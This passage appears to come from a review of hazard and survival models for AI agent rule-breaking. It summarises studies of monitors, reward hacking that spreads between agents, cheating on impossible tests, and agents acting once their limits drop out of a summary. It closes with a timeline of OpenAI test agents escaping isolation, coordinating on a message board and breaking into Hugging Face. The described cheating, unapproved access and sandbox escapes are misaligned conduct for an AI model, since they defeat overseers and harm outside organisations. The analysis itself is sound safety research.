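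The probability of an eventual violation falls below 100% if the model also lets a run end when the agent finishes its task. Suppose an agent at the critical level has a 7% chance of a violation at each step, as in the published matrix, and a 12% chance of finishing its task. The probability that it ever commits a violation is then 7 ÷ (7 + 12) = 37%. The matrix implies that an agent starting at the safe level takes 14 steps on average to reach a violation, but the average run lasted only 8.3 steps. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the 100% result applies only to agents that run indefinitely, and that what matters in practice is the risk within the expected length of a task.

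*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a chain with two endings, success and failure. It also handles censoring, where observation stops before any outcome of interest has happened. If a run is cut off after 30 steps, the method counts those steps and does not guess the ending. On seven controlled sets of runs, it predicted the share of agents that would have succeeded by a given step to within about 5 percentage points. The paper leaves tests on raw runs from standard agent benchmarks to future work.

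A model of loss of control would also need transitions back to lower levels. This model treats a violation as permanent, which makes sense for actions that cannot be undone, such as sending an email. But an agent becomes less dangerous if a company revokes its password, and the model's levels cannot show that.

### What the labels and the test can support

Dhodapkar and Pishori rejected the Markov assumption with a chi-squared test (p < 0.001). The present level alone predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%, and adding the level before that raised it to 83.6%. Some of this improvement could come from differences between task types, since an agent's earlier levels give clues about the kind of task it is doing. They kept the model that uses only the present level because it is faster and a monitor that also used earlier levels performed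 no better.

The labels are a more serious problem. Fixed rules labeled 85% of the steps, and Claude Haiku, another AI model, labeled the rest. The labels depend mainly on which tool the agent used and don't reflect what an email contained, so an agent that removed every name from the customer feedback before sending it would get the same label as one that pasted in the raw records. Dhodapkar and Pishori concede that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks. It could explain much of the 100% rate, because an agent can hardly write to a client about sensitive material without reading it and then using the network.

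All 357 runs used one model. Another 19 runs with Claude Haiku gave similar rates, but Haiku belongs to the same family, and 19 runs are too few to show much.

### The monitor

Dhodapkar and Pishori turned the matrices for the four task types into a monitor. At each step, the monitor looks up the chance of a violation in the next few steps and raises an alarm if that chance is above a threshold. On the 72 runs set aside for testing, it caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). The warnings came 3.7 steps before the violation on average. An AI judge that examined each step separately caught 52.6% of violations, with false alarms in 38.2% of safe runs.

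A much simpler rule, flagging every communication and data-handling run before the agent did anything, would probably have done as well as the monitor. The test set was a 20% sample with the same mix of tasks and violations as the whole, so it should contain about 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 with violations. Flagging all 40 would catch 36 of the 38 violations and raise 4 false alarms, exactly the monitor's score. The monitor had access to the type of each task and the AI judge did not, which may explain most of the monitor's lead. A fairer test would compare runs of the same type, for example by checking whether the monitor can separate the 16 data-handling runs with violations from the 4 without.

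The 3.7 steps of warning are also hard to convert into time for people to respond. If a step takes ten seconds, the warning comes 37 seconds before the violation. That is long enough for software to block the next action, but not for a person to read an alert and work out what is happening.

### Interrupting an agent before it does harm

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as Pro2Guard, also learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and tests what happens when the monitor acts on its predictions. Each state is a combination of true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. In one household task, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 transitions from the state where it was in the kitchen with the stove off, so the chain gives that move a probability of 17%.

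Some of Wang and colleagues' rules have deadlines, such as requiring a self-driving car to stop within ten seconds of meeting a yellow light. They handle these by including the time left in the state, the same method used to turn a semi-Markov model into a Markov one.

For the household tasks, each chain was learned from 30 runs of an agent built on GPT-4o mini. When the predicted chance of staying safe fell below a threshold, the monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to the agent's instructions and let it continue.

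| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all the harm but also nearly all the work. A warning prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs and kept about 80% of the completed tasks. In a model, stopping is a transition to an end state that competes with both task completion and harm, while a warning leaves the agent running at a lower hazard. The chain came from runs without warnings, so an analyst would need a second set of runs, with warnings, to predict what an agent will do after one.

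Wang and colleagues also tested the method on driving software that doesn't use a language model. At a 30% threshold, the monitor warned of every violation and raised no false alarms, but the warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. At 70%, the longest warning time was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor raised false alarms in every safe scenario.

They say the Markov assumption could undermine their results. Their 30 runs are also far fewer than the 185 or more that their calculations require for a formal guarantee of accuracy, and some household cases require up to about 100,000.

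### Agents tempted to claim a reward early

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's failure. Two studies from Carleton University apply it to AI agents using a version of the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could have a treat now or a better one if they waited. At each step, the agent chooses to wait or to eat the marshmallow. It earns one point if it eats, which ends the run, and two if it waits until the end.

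Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 agents on eight models for up to 20 steps. They varied whether agents could see each other's choices, whether they had to question themselves before deciding, and what role they played, such as a child who craves sweets. They then fitted this model of the hazard h:

```
log( h / (1 − h) ) = a(t) + effects of the agent's conditions
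```

The term a(t) has a separate value for each step, so the hazard can rise and fall in any pattern. Bogdanov and colleagues treat agents that never claim early as censored at step 20. Those agents have finished the game and can no longer give in, so modeling finishing the game as a second outcome would describe them better.

In all, 17.6% claimed early, including 6.2% at the first step. After that, the hazard averaged about 0.7% a step. A constant hazard that produced the same total would be about 1% a step and would predict only a sixth of the claims seen at the first step. A monitor that started at the second step would miss about a third of the early claims.

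The models followed at least three patterns that the average doesn't show. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low and nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B gave in mostly at the start. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had one peak early and another late. A transition rate from one model could therefore be wrong for another both in its size and in how it changes over time.

In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) ran 19,200 agents using only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At the first step, 12.5% of the agents claimed, and 24.1% claimed overall. Agents that could not see others' choices had a lower hazard of claiming, with an odds ratio of 0.78 (roughly 22% lower when the hazard is small). The same comparison across the eight models showed almost no effect, with an odds ratio of 0.99. Forcing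 agents to question themselves made them more likely to claim, with odds ratios of 1.42 for the single model and 1.10 for the eight.

The assigned roles had the largest effects. In the single-model study, playing a child raised the odds of giving in 66-fold compared with playing an adult. When Manakina and colleagues removed both the ages and the cravings, nearly every agent waited to the end. The early claims were mostly a result of the role-play. The game allows an agent to eat the marshmallow, so claiming it early is a poor choice but doesn't break a rule. These studies are useful evidence that hazards change during a run, but they reveal little about how large the hazard of a real violation is.

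### Missing limits and available opportunities

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) from the Chinese company Tencent tested what makes the hazard jump. They gave agents ordinary office and engineering tasks, with limits on what the agents were allowed to do. They independently varied whether the task was urgent, whether the agent could still see its limits, and whether the environment offered a forbidden action that would work. The agents always had a permitted way to proceed.

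They removed the limits in a realistic way. When an agent works for a long time, its software often replaces the full history with a summary to save space. In half of the runs, the summary kept the goal and the progress so far but left out the prohibitions. In the main experiment, with five models and six kinds of task, agents took a forbidden action with a real effect at these rates:

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
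|---|---|---|
| **Limits in view** | 0% | 9.3% |
| **Limits missing** | 0% | 55% |

Each figure comes from 300 runs. Urgency had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% in the runs with missing limits and an available action.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* summarizes this result by saying that both conditions have to hold. That is slightly too strong, since 9.3% of agents crossed a limit they could still see.

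In ten new kinds of task, 62% of agents crossed a limit when the task was urgent, the limits were out of view and there was an opportunity to cross them. The rate ranged from 30% for one model to 92% for another. When Ying and colleagues repeated these runs with the limits in view, none of the 250 agents crossed one. On four of the tasks, agents given a summary that included the limits never took a forbidden action, while agents whose summary left them out did so 87% of the time. In one of those tasks, the operator told the agent to prepare a rollback of some failed software but not carry it out, and to wait for the release owner if a check failed. The agent carried out the rollback when its summary omitted the prohibition, and asked the owner when the summary included it.

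The label "loss of control" overstates what happens here. An agent isn't resisting anyone when it breaks a rule that is missing from its current instructions, and the operator could stop it easily. The experimenters also removed the limits on purpose, so the results don't show how often real summaries drop them.

A model's state should therefore include whether the agent still has its limits. If a summary dropped them in one run in ten, and every run then met one opportunity to violate them, the overall violation rate would be 0.9 × 9.3% + 0.1 × 55% ≈ 14%. About 40% of the violations would come from the tenth of runs that lost the limits. Restating the limits to those agents would return them to the lower hazard without stopping their work.

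The zeros in the left column also show that elapsed time alone is a poor predictor of violations, since an agent with no forbidden action available can work all day without crossing a limit. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) measures the hazard per safety-critical opportunity instead of per turn. If each opportunity carried the 9.3% hazard, five of them would give a 39% chance of at least one violation, whether they came within an hour or a month. With the 55% hazard, the chance would be 98%. Ying and colleagues report one rate per run, so their results can't show whether the hazard stays constant across opportunities.

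### Cheating that spreads between agents

The models in these studies describe one agent at a time. If agents influence each other, an agent's hazard also depends on what the agents around it are doing. Vaid (2026) measured this influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy the test and to report a task they couldn't complete.

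When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated. In most experiments, Vaid planted a cheat in the record and varied it, so the difference is strong evidence that seeing the cheat caused the copying.

The effect levels off quickly. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 17% with no accepted cheats in view to 58% with one and 68% with three. If each cheat had an independent chance of influencing the agent, three would have raised the rate to about 89%. An epidemic model that treated every exposure as independent would overestimate the spread in this case. The rates also differ between AI models. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86% with one cheat in view, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs with a cheat in view.

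Cheats still influenced other agents after they were caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Rejected cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could read them, so a model that treats detection as a safe ending would miss those 59.

Warnings worked if they came early enough. When an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat that nobody had yet marked as accepted, 20% of the agents that saw the warning cheated. When the same warning came after acceptance, 82% still cheated. In this experiment, the intervention window closes when the automatic check approves the work, which could happen within seconds in a real system.

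Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each connected to six neighbors, with one planted cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, or about 40% growth per round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This gap may overstate the influence of neighbors because each network worked on one problem at a time. If agents cheat more on some problems than others, cheaters will have cheating neighbors even without copying. Warnings posted by the planted honest agents held the share of cheaters to 12% after three rounds.

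An analyst can represent the influence of neighboring agents by making an agent's escalation hazard depend on how many of its neighbors have already escalated. If the hazard is 2% for agents with no cheating neighbor, a Markov model of a single agent would look reassuring, but it would badly underestimate the risk of the same agent escalating in a group where cheating had started.

In one experiment, the influence also lasted into a new problem. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem that had an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so restarting an agent removed most of the effect, at least in this setting. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

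## Escape risk per attempt, and what published records allow

Most tests of AI agents report a single rate, such as the share of runs in which the agent broke a rule, but that rate depends on how many tries the agent had. An agent that breaks out of its limits in 9% of runs with ten tries might do so in 43% of runs with a hundred. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, by Mohamed Aly Bouke of Multimedia University in Malaysia, models this dependence and checks whether published records contain the data the model needs.

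### The model

In Bouke's model, an agent makes one attempt after another until the run ends or its attempt budget is used up. An attempt can be a tool call, a turn or some other unit, as long as researchers fix it in advance. A run can end in three ways:

- approved completion, with hazard *s*, where the agent finishes the task within its limits
- safe stopping, with hazard *g*, where it declares the task infeasible or refers it to a person, and does nothing more
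- escape, with hazard *e*, where one of its actions has an effect outside its limits

If an attempt doesn't end the run, the agent continues to the next one. A monitor that can end the run adds a fourth hazard, *d*. The hazards sum to *h*, the chance that the run ends at a given attempt. Escape here can be minor, such as changing a file that the agent was told to leave alone.

The escape hazard is the product of two probabilities:

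```
e = a × b
```

The escape hazard per attempt is *ab*, where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits and *b* is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. If *a* is 20% and *b* is 5%, the hazard is 0.01. The environment blocks the agent on another 19% of attempts, and the run continues.

Two results that Bouke cites show why separating attempts from successes is useful. In a study by Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), one model tried a prohibited action in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another study, an agent tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. Judging by successes alone would make the second agent look safer, although it tried more often. But this doesn't cleanly separate the agent from its environment, because what an agent tries depends on what is available and what has already failed, and its choice of method affects whether it succeeds.

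To escape at the third attempt, a run has to survive the first two, which has probability (1 − h)², and then escape. If the hazards are constant, adding up these probabilities over a budget of K attempts gives the cumulative risk:

```
F(K) = e + e(1 − h) + e(1 − h)² + … + e(1 − h)^(K−1)
     = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]
```

Bouke compares two agents that are each as likely to escape as to complete the task at any attempt, and that never stop safely:

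| Escape hazard | Completion hazard | Risk in 10 attempts | Risk in 100 attempts | Risk with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.434 | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.446 | 0.500 | 0.5 |

Bouke prints 0.092 for the first agent, but the formula gives 0.0915. The ratio of the two hazards is the same for both agents, so you can't tell from it that one is almost five times as likely as the other to escape within ten attempts.

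As the budget grows, the risk approaches e ÷ h, the escape hazard's share of the total hazard, as in the Markov model. On an impossible task, *s* is zero, so an agent that never gives up and has no monitor will eventually escape, however small *e* is. If *e* is 0.01, that agent's risk is 63% after 100 attempts. If it has a 4% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, the risk never exceeds 20%.

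When people do the stopping, the interruption hazard per attempt depends on how fast the system works. In stage 1 of the invented example, the daily hazards are 0.2 for escalation and 0.3 for interruption. If the system makes ten attempts a day, these are about 0.02 and 0.03 per attempt, and the limit is 0.4, as before. If it works twice as fast, each attempt is just as likely to succeed, but people have half as long to notice between attempts. The interruption hazard falls to 0.015 per attempt, and the limit rises to 0.57. A value of *d* measured on a slow agent therefore doesn't apply to a fast one.

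### The largest safe budget

Setting F(K) equal to a tolerated risk ε and solving for K gives the largest budget that keeps the risk within that tolerance:

```
K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h),  rounded down
```

At a tolerance of 5%, the first agent in the table is allowed five attempts, because its risk is 4.8% after five and 5.7% after six. The second agent is allowed none, because a single attempt carries a 10% risk. No limit is necessary if the tolerance is at least e ÷ h.

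The formula assumes that the hazards are the same across attempts and budgets. But an agent that knows it has one attempt left may be more willing to cheat. If the hazards vary, an analyst has to add up the risk attempt by attempt, using hazards measured under the budget in question.

### Many agents at once

If N agents have separate budgets and don't affect one another, the chance that at least one escapes is:

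```
1 − (1 − F(K))^N
```

Ten copies of the first agent with ten attempts each have a 62% chance of at least one escape. One copy with 100 attempts has a 43% chance, because it stops when it finishes the task, whereas in the group the other copies continue after one finishes. An analyst can treat a group as one agent with a larger budget only if all the agents stop as soon as one finishes and their attempts are interchangeable.

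The formula's 62% also assumes that escapes are independent, which may not be true even if the agents can't communicate. If whether an agent escapes depended entirely on its task, ten agents with the same task would either all escape or all fail to, and the chance of at least one escape would be 9%. At the other extreme, if no two agents ever escaped together, the chance would be 91%.

The formula fails when agents share information, because sharing changes the hazards. An agent that posts a password or a map of the network raises *b* for the agents that read it. Posting a correct answer raises *s*, and posting a warning may raise *g*. In Vaid's experiments, *a* rose when agents copied cheats from a shared record.

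Sharing a method after the first escape can greatly increase the number of agents that escape, but it can't change the chance that at least one does. If one of the ten agents posts a method that always works, *b* rises from 5% to 100% for the others, and an agent with five attempts left escapes with probability 0.66 instead of 0.05.

In the Hugging Face incident, agents were linked by their tasks and by a communication channel. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and about 1,200 joined an improvised message board, usually because they had impossible tasks. Bouke proposes directly testing the effect of sharing by comparing groups with a channel to groups without one, keeping the total number of attempts equal.

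### What an option to stop does

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in ordinary programming tasks so that they contradict the instructions. Correct code can't pass, so any pass counts as cheating. In one version, the tests require the same code to give two different results. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks of this kind drawn from SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs.

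Zhong and colleagues then told the models to submit a set phrase if they found an error in the task. Submitting the phrase ended the run immediately. GPT-5's rate fell to 9%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

This looks like a rise in safe stopping, but Bouke points out that the published rates can't prove it. Suppose that each of the ten submissions allowed is an attempt and that the hazards are constant. Without the option, GPT-5's escape hazard is about 0.075 per submission. Two very different changes would lower its cheating to 9%:

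| | Escape hazard | Safe-stop hazard | Runs that cheat | Runs that flag the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to stop | 0.075 | 0 | 54% | 0% |
| Agent as willing to cheat, but usually flags first | 0.075 | 0.76 | 9% | 91% |
| Agent never flags, but is less willing to cheat | 0.009 | 0 | 9% | 0% |

A count of flagged runs would distinguish the last two rows, but according to Bouke, the benchmark did not record flagging as a separate outcome. The third row is plausible because, on a related set of tasks, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by changing only the instructions.

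Hiding the tests from the agents brought cheating close to zero but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. In Bouke's terms, hiding the tests lowers *b*, since an agent can hardly tailor its code to a test it hasn't seen.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, recorded both outcomes. Eight models worked on nine programming problems with faulty tests, for 360 runs in each of four conditions. The conditions varied in whether the models had a tool for reporting a fault, a written policy against cheating, or both.

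| Condition | Runs with cheating | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | – |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Policy | 9.7% | – |
| Both | 5.3% | 26.4% |

The policy alone cut cheating by more than half without adding any way to report, so instructions alone can lower *a*. Agents cheated in only two of the 154 runs with a report. But the tool alone produced reports in 16.4% of runs and lowered cheating by only 8.6 percentage points, so nearly half of the reporting agents, if not more, would probably not have cheated even without the tool.

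Gomez acknowledges that the prompts that introduced the tool also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests. The effect of the tool is therefore mixed with the effect of that advice. Reporting did not end the run, so it isn't a safe stop in Bouke's sense.

### Hazards that change between attempts

ImpossibleBench also provides evidence against a constant hazard. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across all models from 33% to 38%. If each submission carried a 33% chance of cheating, ten submissions would lead to cheating in 98% of runs. Either most cheating happens at the first submission, or some models and tasks almost always lead to cheating and others almost never do.

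Newer models also cheat early. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude models impossible programming tasks and found cheating in 21.7% of runs for Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. Half of the 55 cheats whose timing Ghosh analyzed happened by the fourth turn, and 16 happened before the agent had run any test.

Other evidence suggests that the hazard rises as a task goes badly. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern of internal activity in three open-weight models that strengthens as failures accumulate and rises over the turns before a cheat. Moderately weakening this pattern made one of the models, Qwen, cheat less.

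A budget cap limits only the risk that builds up over attempts. In ImpossibleBench, allowing a single submission would have prevented about an eighth of the cheating.

### The audit of incidents

Bouke searched for incidents and agent evaluations published between January 1, 2025 and September 26, 2026, and stopped when two consecutive rounds of searching found nothing new. The sources included preprint listings, conference pages, developers' publications and two incident databases. An incident qualified if an AI agent caused or attempted an effect outside its approved limits and the developer, an evaluator or a government body reported it first-hand. An evaluation qualified if an agent took more than one step and the researchers measured something relevant, such as unauthorized actions or stopping on an infeasible task.

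The search found 22 incidents. Twelve happened during evaluations and six during internal tests. In three more, agents in a training or evaluation environment reached public services, and the remaining one happened in ordinary use. In 20 of the 22, the environment allowed an effect outside it. Nineteen involved an open route to the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated.

The 20 out of 22 is not an estimate of *b*. The other two cases were designed experiments whose effects could not leave the test environment, so every incident that could have had an outside effect did. Selection would produce this result, because developers rarely report failed attempts. The reports omit the number of attempts the environment blocked, so neither *a* nor *b* can be calculated from them.

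Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is unusual in reporting how many runs were checked. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude broke into real organizations' systems, or about one in 23,500. It later found a seventh in transcripts that this review had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, so the seven runs amount to about one in 69 million. This rate is far lower mainly because the larger search included many runs that offered little opportunity for such a break-in.

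The rate can be very high when an agent has the opportunity. When Anthropic recreated one incident as a test in which the only solution lay outside the agent's stated limits, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

Thirteen of the 22 incident reports state that the agent continued instead of stopping, and five don't mention stopping. The other four show how hard it is to record a safe stop:

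- Google's Gemini broke off each of its three intrusions when it realized it was attacking a real system.
- An Anthropic research model stopped only after it had broken into a real system. The model ends at the first escape, so it has no place for this. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the stop may have been luck.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times. Its safe-stop hazard was zero although it was clearly willing to stop.
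- In a test of Claude Opus 4, the agent contacted regulators and the media without approval. Bouke counts this as an out-of-scope effect.

### The ratio of 47

In six of the incidents, the agent could not complete its task within its limits. One of these, the Hugging Face incident, provides a number that Bouke can put into the model. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

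Suppose agents discussed 100 tasks. Then 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks came up, or 47%, and 7 of the 700 others, or 1%:

```
(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47
```

The number of tasks discussed cancels out of the ratio. One line of the paper has 0.97 where it should have 0.07. Since 93% is rounded, the true ratio could be between about 44 and 51. The calculation also assumes that both of OpenAI's percentages refer to the same 898 tasks.

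This ratio compares shares of tasks, and the report doesn't give the number of attempts needed to convert it into a ratio of hazards. Agents with unsolved tasks probably kept trying for longer, since OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up and that participation in the board could rise with the amount of reasoning. If every attempt had the same 0.1% chance of leading to the board, a task with 10 attempts would lead there 1% of the time and a task with 600 attempts 45% of the time. The difference in attempts alone could then produce a ratio of 45. A sixtyfold difference is probably unrealistic, so impossible tasks likely raised the hazard as well, but nobody can tell by how much.

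The ratio of 47 is good evidence that the trouble was concentrated in tasks without a known solution. It would be a mistake to multiply an escape hazard by 47 for an impossible task, because the ratio is based on discussions rather than escapes, and agents on the board influenced one another.

### The audit of evaluations

To estimate hazards from a log, an analyst counts how many runs were still going at each attempt and what share of them escaped, completed the task or stopped. The Aalen–Johansen estimator multiplies each escape hazard by the share of runs that reached that attempt and adds the results. Runs that used up their budget count as censored, because nobody knows how they would have ended.

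Counting completed runs as censored overestimates escape risk. *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (2026) examines this error. For the second agent in the first table, the mistake would raise the estimated risk over ten attempts from 0.45 to 0.65, because it treats agents that finished their task as if they would have gone on to face the same hazard.

Bouke checked 102 evaluations for the necessary information:

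| What the evaluation records | Fully | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| An effect outside the limits, or a cheat | 87 | – |
| Safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 | 11 |
| Both of these as outcomes in their own right | 20 | – |
| Blocked attempts separately from successful ones | 11 | 12 |
| An exhausted budget separately from failure | 10 | 10 |
| Each step of each run, in published data | 20 | 6 |
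| Everything the model needs | 0 | 0 |

Seventy-nine evaluations grouped runs that exhausted their budget with other failures, though this count is probably too high because it includes evaluations that don't mention the distinction. Suppose that out of 100 runs with up to ten attempts each, 50 completed the task, 10 escaped and 40 "failed". If those 40 agents had all stopped safely, a larger budget would add no risk. If they had all run out of attempts, doubling the budget would raise the escape rate from 10% to about 14%, assuming constant hazards. The published escape rate would be 10% in both cases.

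The evaluations used seventeen different units of attempt, from a tool call to a minute of elapsed time, so their hazards would often not be comparable. Ninety evaluations don't state whether the agent knew its budget. The study that came closest to meeting all the conditions published 840 runs and recorded both attempted and successful prohibited calls, but didn't record stopping.

### How reliable the counts are

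A second coder answered three of the questions about the incidents without seeing the first answers. The two coders agreed on whether several agents had coordinated in 86% of cases, on safe stopping in 77%, and on whether the task was feasible in only 55%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.33 for feasibility. Nearly all of the feasibility disagreements were between a definite answer and "unknown". The count of six infeasible tasks is therefore unreliable, which matters because impossible tasks are central to the model's account of why agents escape.

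Agreement on the evaluations was also moderate. In a sample of 30, the two coders agreed on the unit of attempt only half the time. A third pass covered 50 evaluations, including all those that published step-by-step data. In about a tenth of its 550 decisions, the new answer matched neither earlier one. The other 52 evaluations had only one coder. Bouke recalculated the main counts with every doubtful answer resolved one way and then the other. The number of evaluations with both outcomes ranged from 19 to 27, and none met every condition in either case.

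The audit's questions also come from Bouke's own model, so an evaluation can fail the audit and still be good at what it set out to measure, such as whether a new model cheats less than the last one under the same budget. Because none of the 102 passes, nobody can yet fit Bouke's model to published data, but this is weak evidence about the quality of the evaluations. The 87 in the table also combine two different things, since an agent that games a programming test has not necessarily affected anything outside its environment.

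### A reporting standard

Bouke proposes a minimum set of facts that evaluations should publish. Each would make a particular quantity possible to estimate:

| What to publish | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The unit of attempt, the budget, and the attempt at which each run ended | The escape hazard at each attempt |
| Safe stopping as a separate ending | The safe-stop hazard, and with it the limit on escape risk |
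| Which runs used up their budget | The number of runs still at risk at each attempt |
| Blocked and successful out-of-scope attempts | Separate estimates of *a* and *b* |
| Whether the agent knew its budget | A judgment on whether the results apply to other budgets |
| Which runs shared a task or a channel | A test of whether groups escape more often than independent agents |

Separate estimates of *a* and *b* would help most. Suppose 1,000 attempts include 200 outside the limits, of which the environment blocks 198. Then *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.01. A company whose own controls let through 10% of such attempts could expect an escape hazard of about 0.02 instead of 0.002, if the agent behaved the same way there. Researchers who don't want to publish full transcripts because they might reveal working attacks could publish only the number of each kind of event at each attempt.

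Bouke has written software that calculates the hazards from such records, but has tested only that it runs correctly, using a small AI model. Better records also wouldn't make rare escapes easier to observe.

Bouke asks that incident reports state whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits, whether it had a way to stop and used it, what let the effect through, how many agents were involved and how they communicated, and the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure. Most reports on incidents in evaluations omit the detection date. One exception concerns an OpenAI agent and an Australian government statistics portal. The event took place on June 18, 2026, and OpenAI detected it 54 days later, on August 11.

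## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026 as a test case

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test for time-dependent models because investigators have published dates for the agents' steps and for many of the human decisions in between. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI can exploit software flaws. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the agents could do.

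Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report. METR, with Redwood Research, independently studied the agents' behavior, mainly from July 7 to July 13. They did not study how OpenAI detected or responded to the problem, so the account of OpenAI's decisions relies on the company's own statements. OpenAI did hire the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its key findings.

### The sequence

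On May 12, during a training run, an agent that was missing a file left a message for other agents in an internal service they all shared. Others found the message and began leaving their own. By May 26, agents were also using the service to reach the internet without approval, and around that time an internal team saw both the messages and the internet access. The activity continued into June. On June 11, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model that had access to the same service, according to the timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on an OpenAI conference talk.

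On the evening of June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service and created accounts for themselves. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to the run and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

The agents then generated so much traffic that the service crashed late on July 4. When another alert came on July 5, responders found an unauthorized administrator account. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 1:16 a.m. on July 6 (all times here are UTC). According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know there was a message board or why it mattered.

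OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The earliest transcripts METR studied begin at about 9 p.m. that day. Agents reached the public internet again at 12:06 a.m. on July 8, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. A second board soon became the main one, and METR counted 53 agents posting on it within three hours of its first message. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used it.

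Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems at 4:38 a.m. on July 11. That afternoon they began running their own commands there, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several of the company's computer clusters. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, places the intrusion "over a weekend" but doesn't give the time when staff cut the agents off. The company's later and longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), dates the last recovered action to 2:14 p.m. on July 13, in a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the security team had already cut network access by then, so the cut-off probably came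 no later than the early afternoon of July 13.

Hugging Face did not stop all of the agents. At about 1:30 a.m. on July 12, many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process ended their runs, and nothing suggests that anyone had detected the attack by then.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it did not know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17 (July 16 in Willison's timeline), but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 p.m. on July 19, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to the ExploitGym runs, and at 5:37 p.m. responders began stopping them. The next day, OpenAI told Hugging Face about credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and OpenAI realized that its models were probably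 behind the break-in. OpenAI found and shut down one last version of the model family on July 29.

### Stages and intervals

The sequence includes a return path, because the agents regained access after OpenAI had restored the service:

```
Unapproved messages
  |
  | May 26
  v
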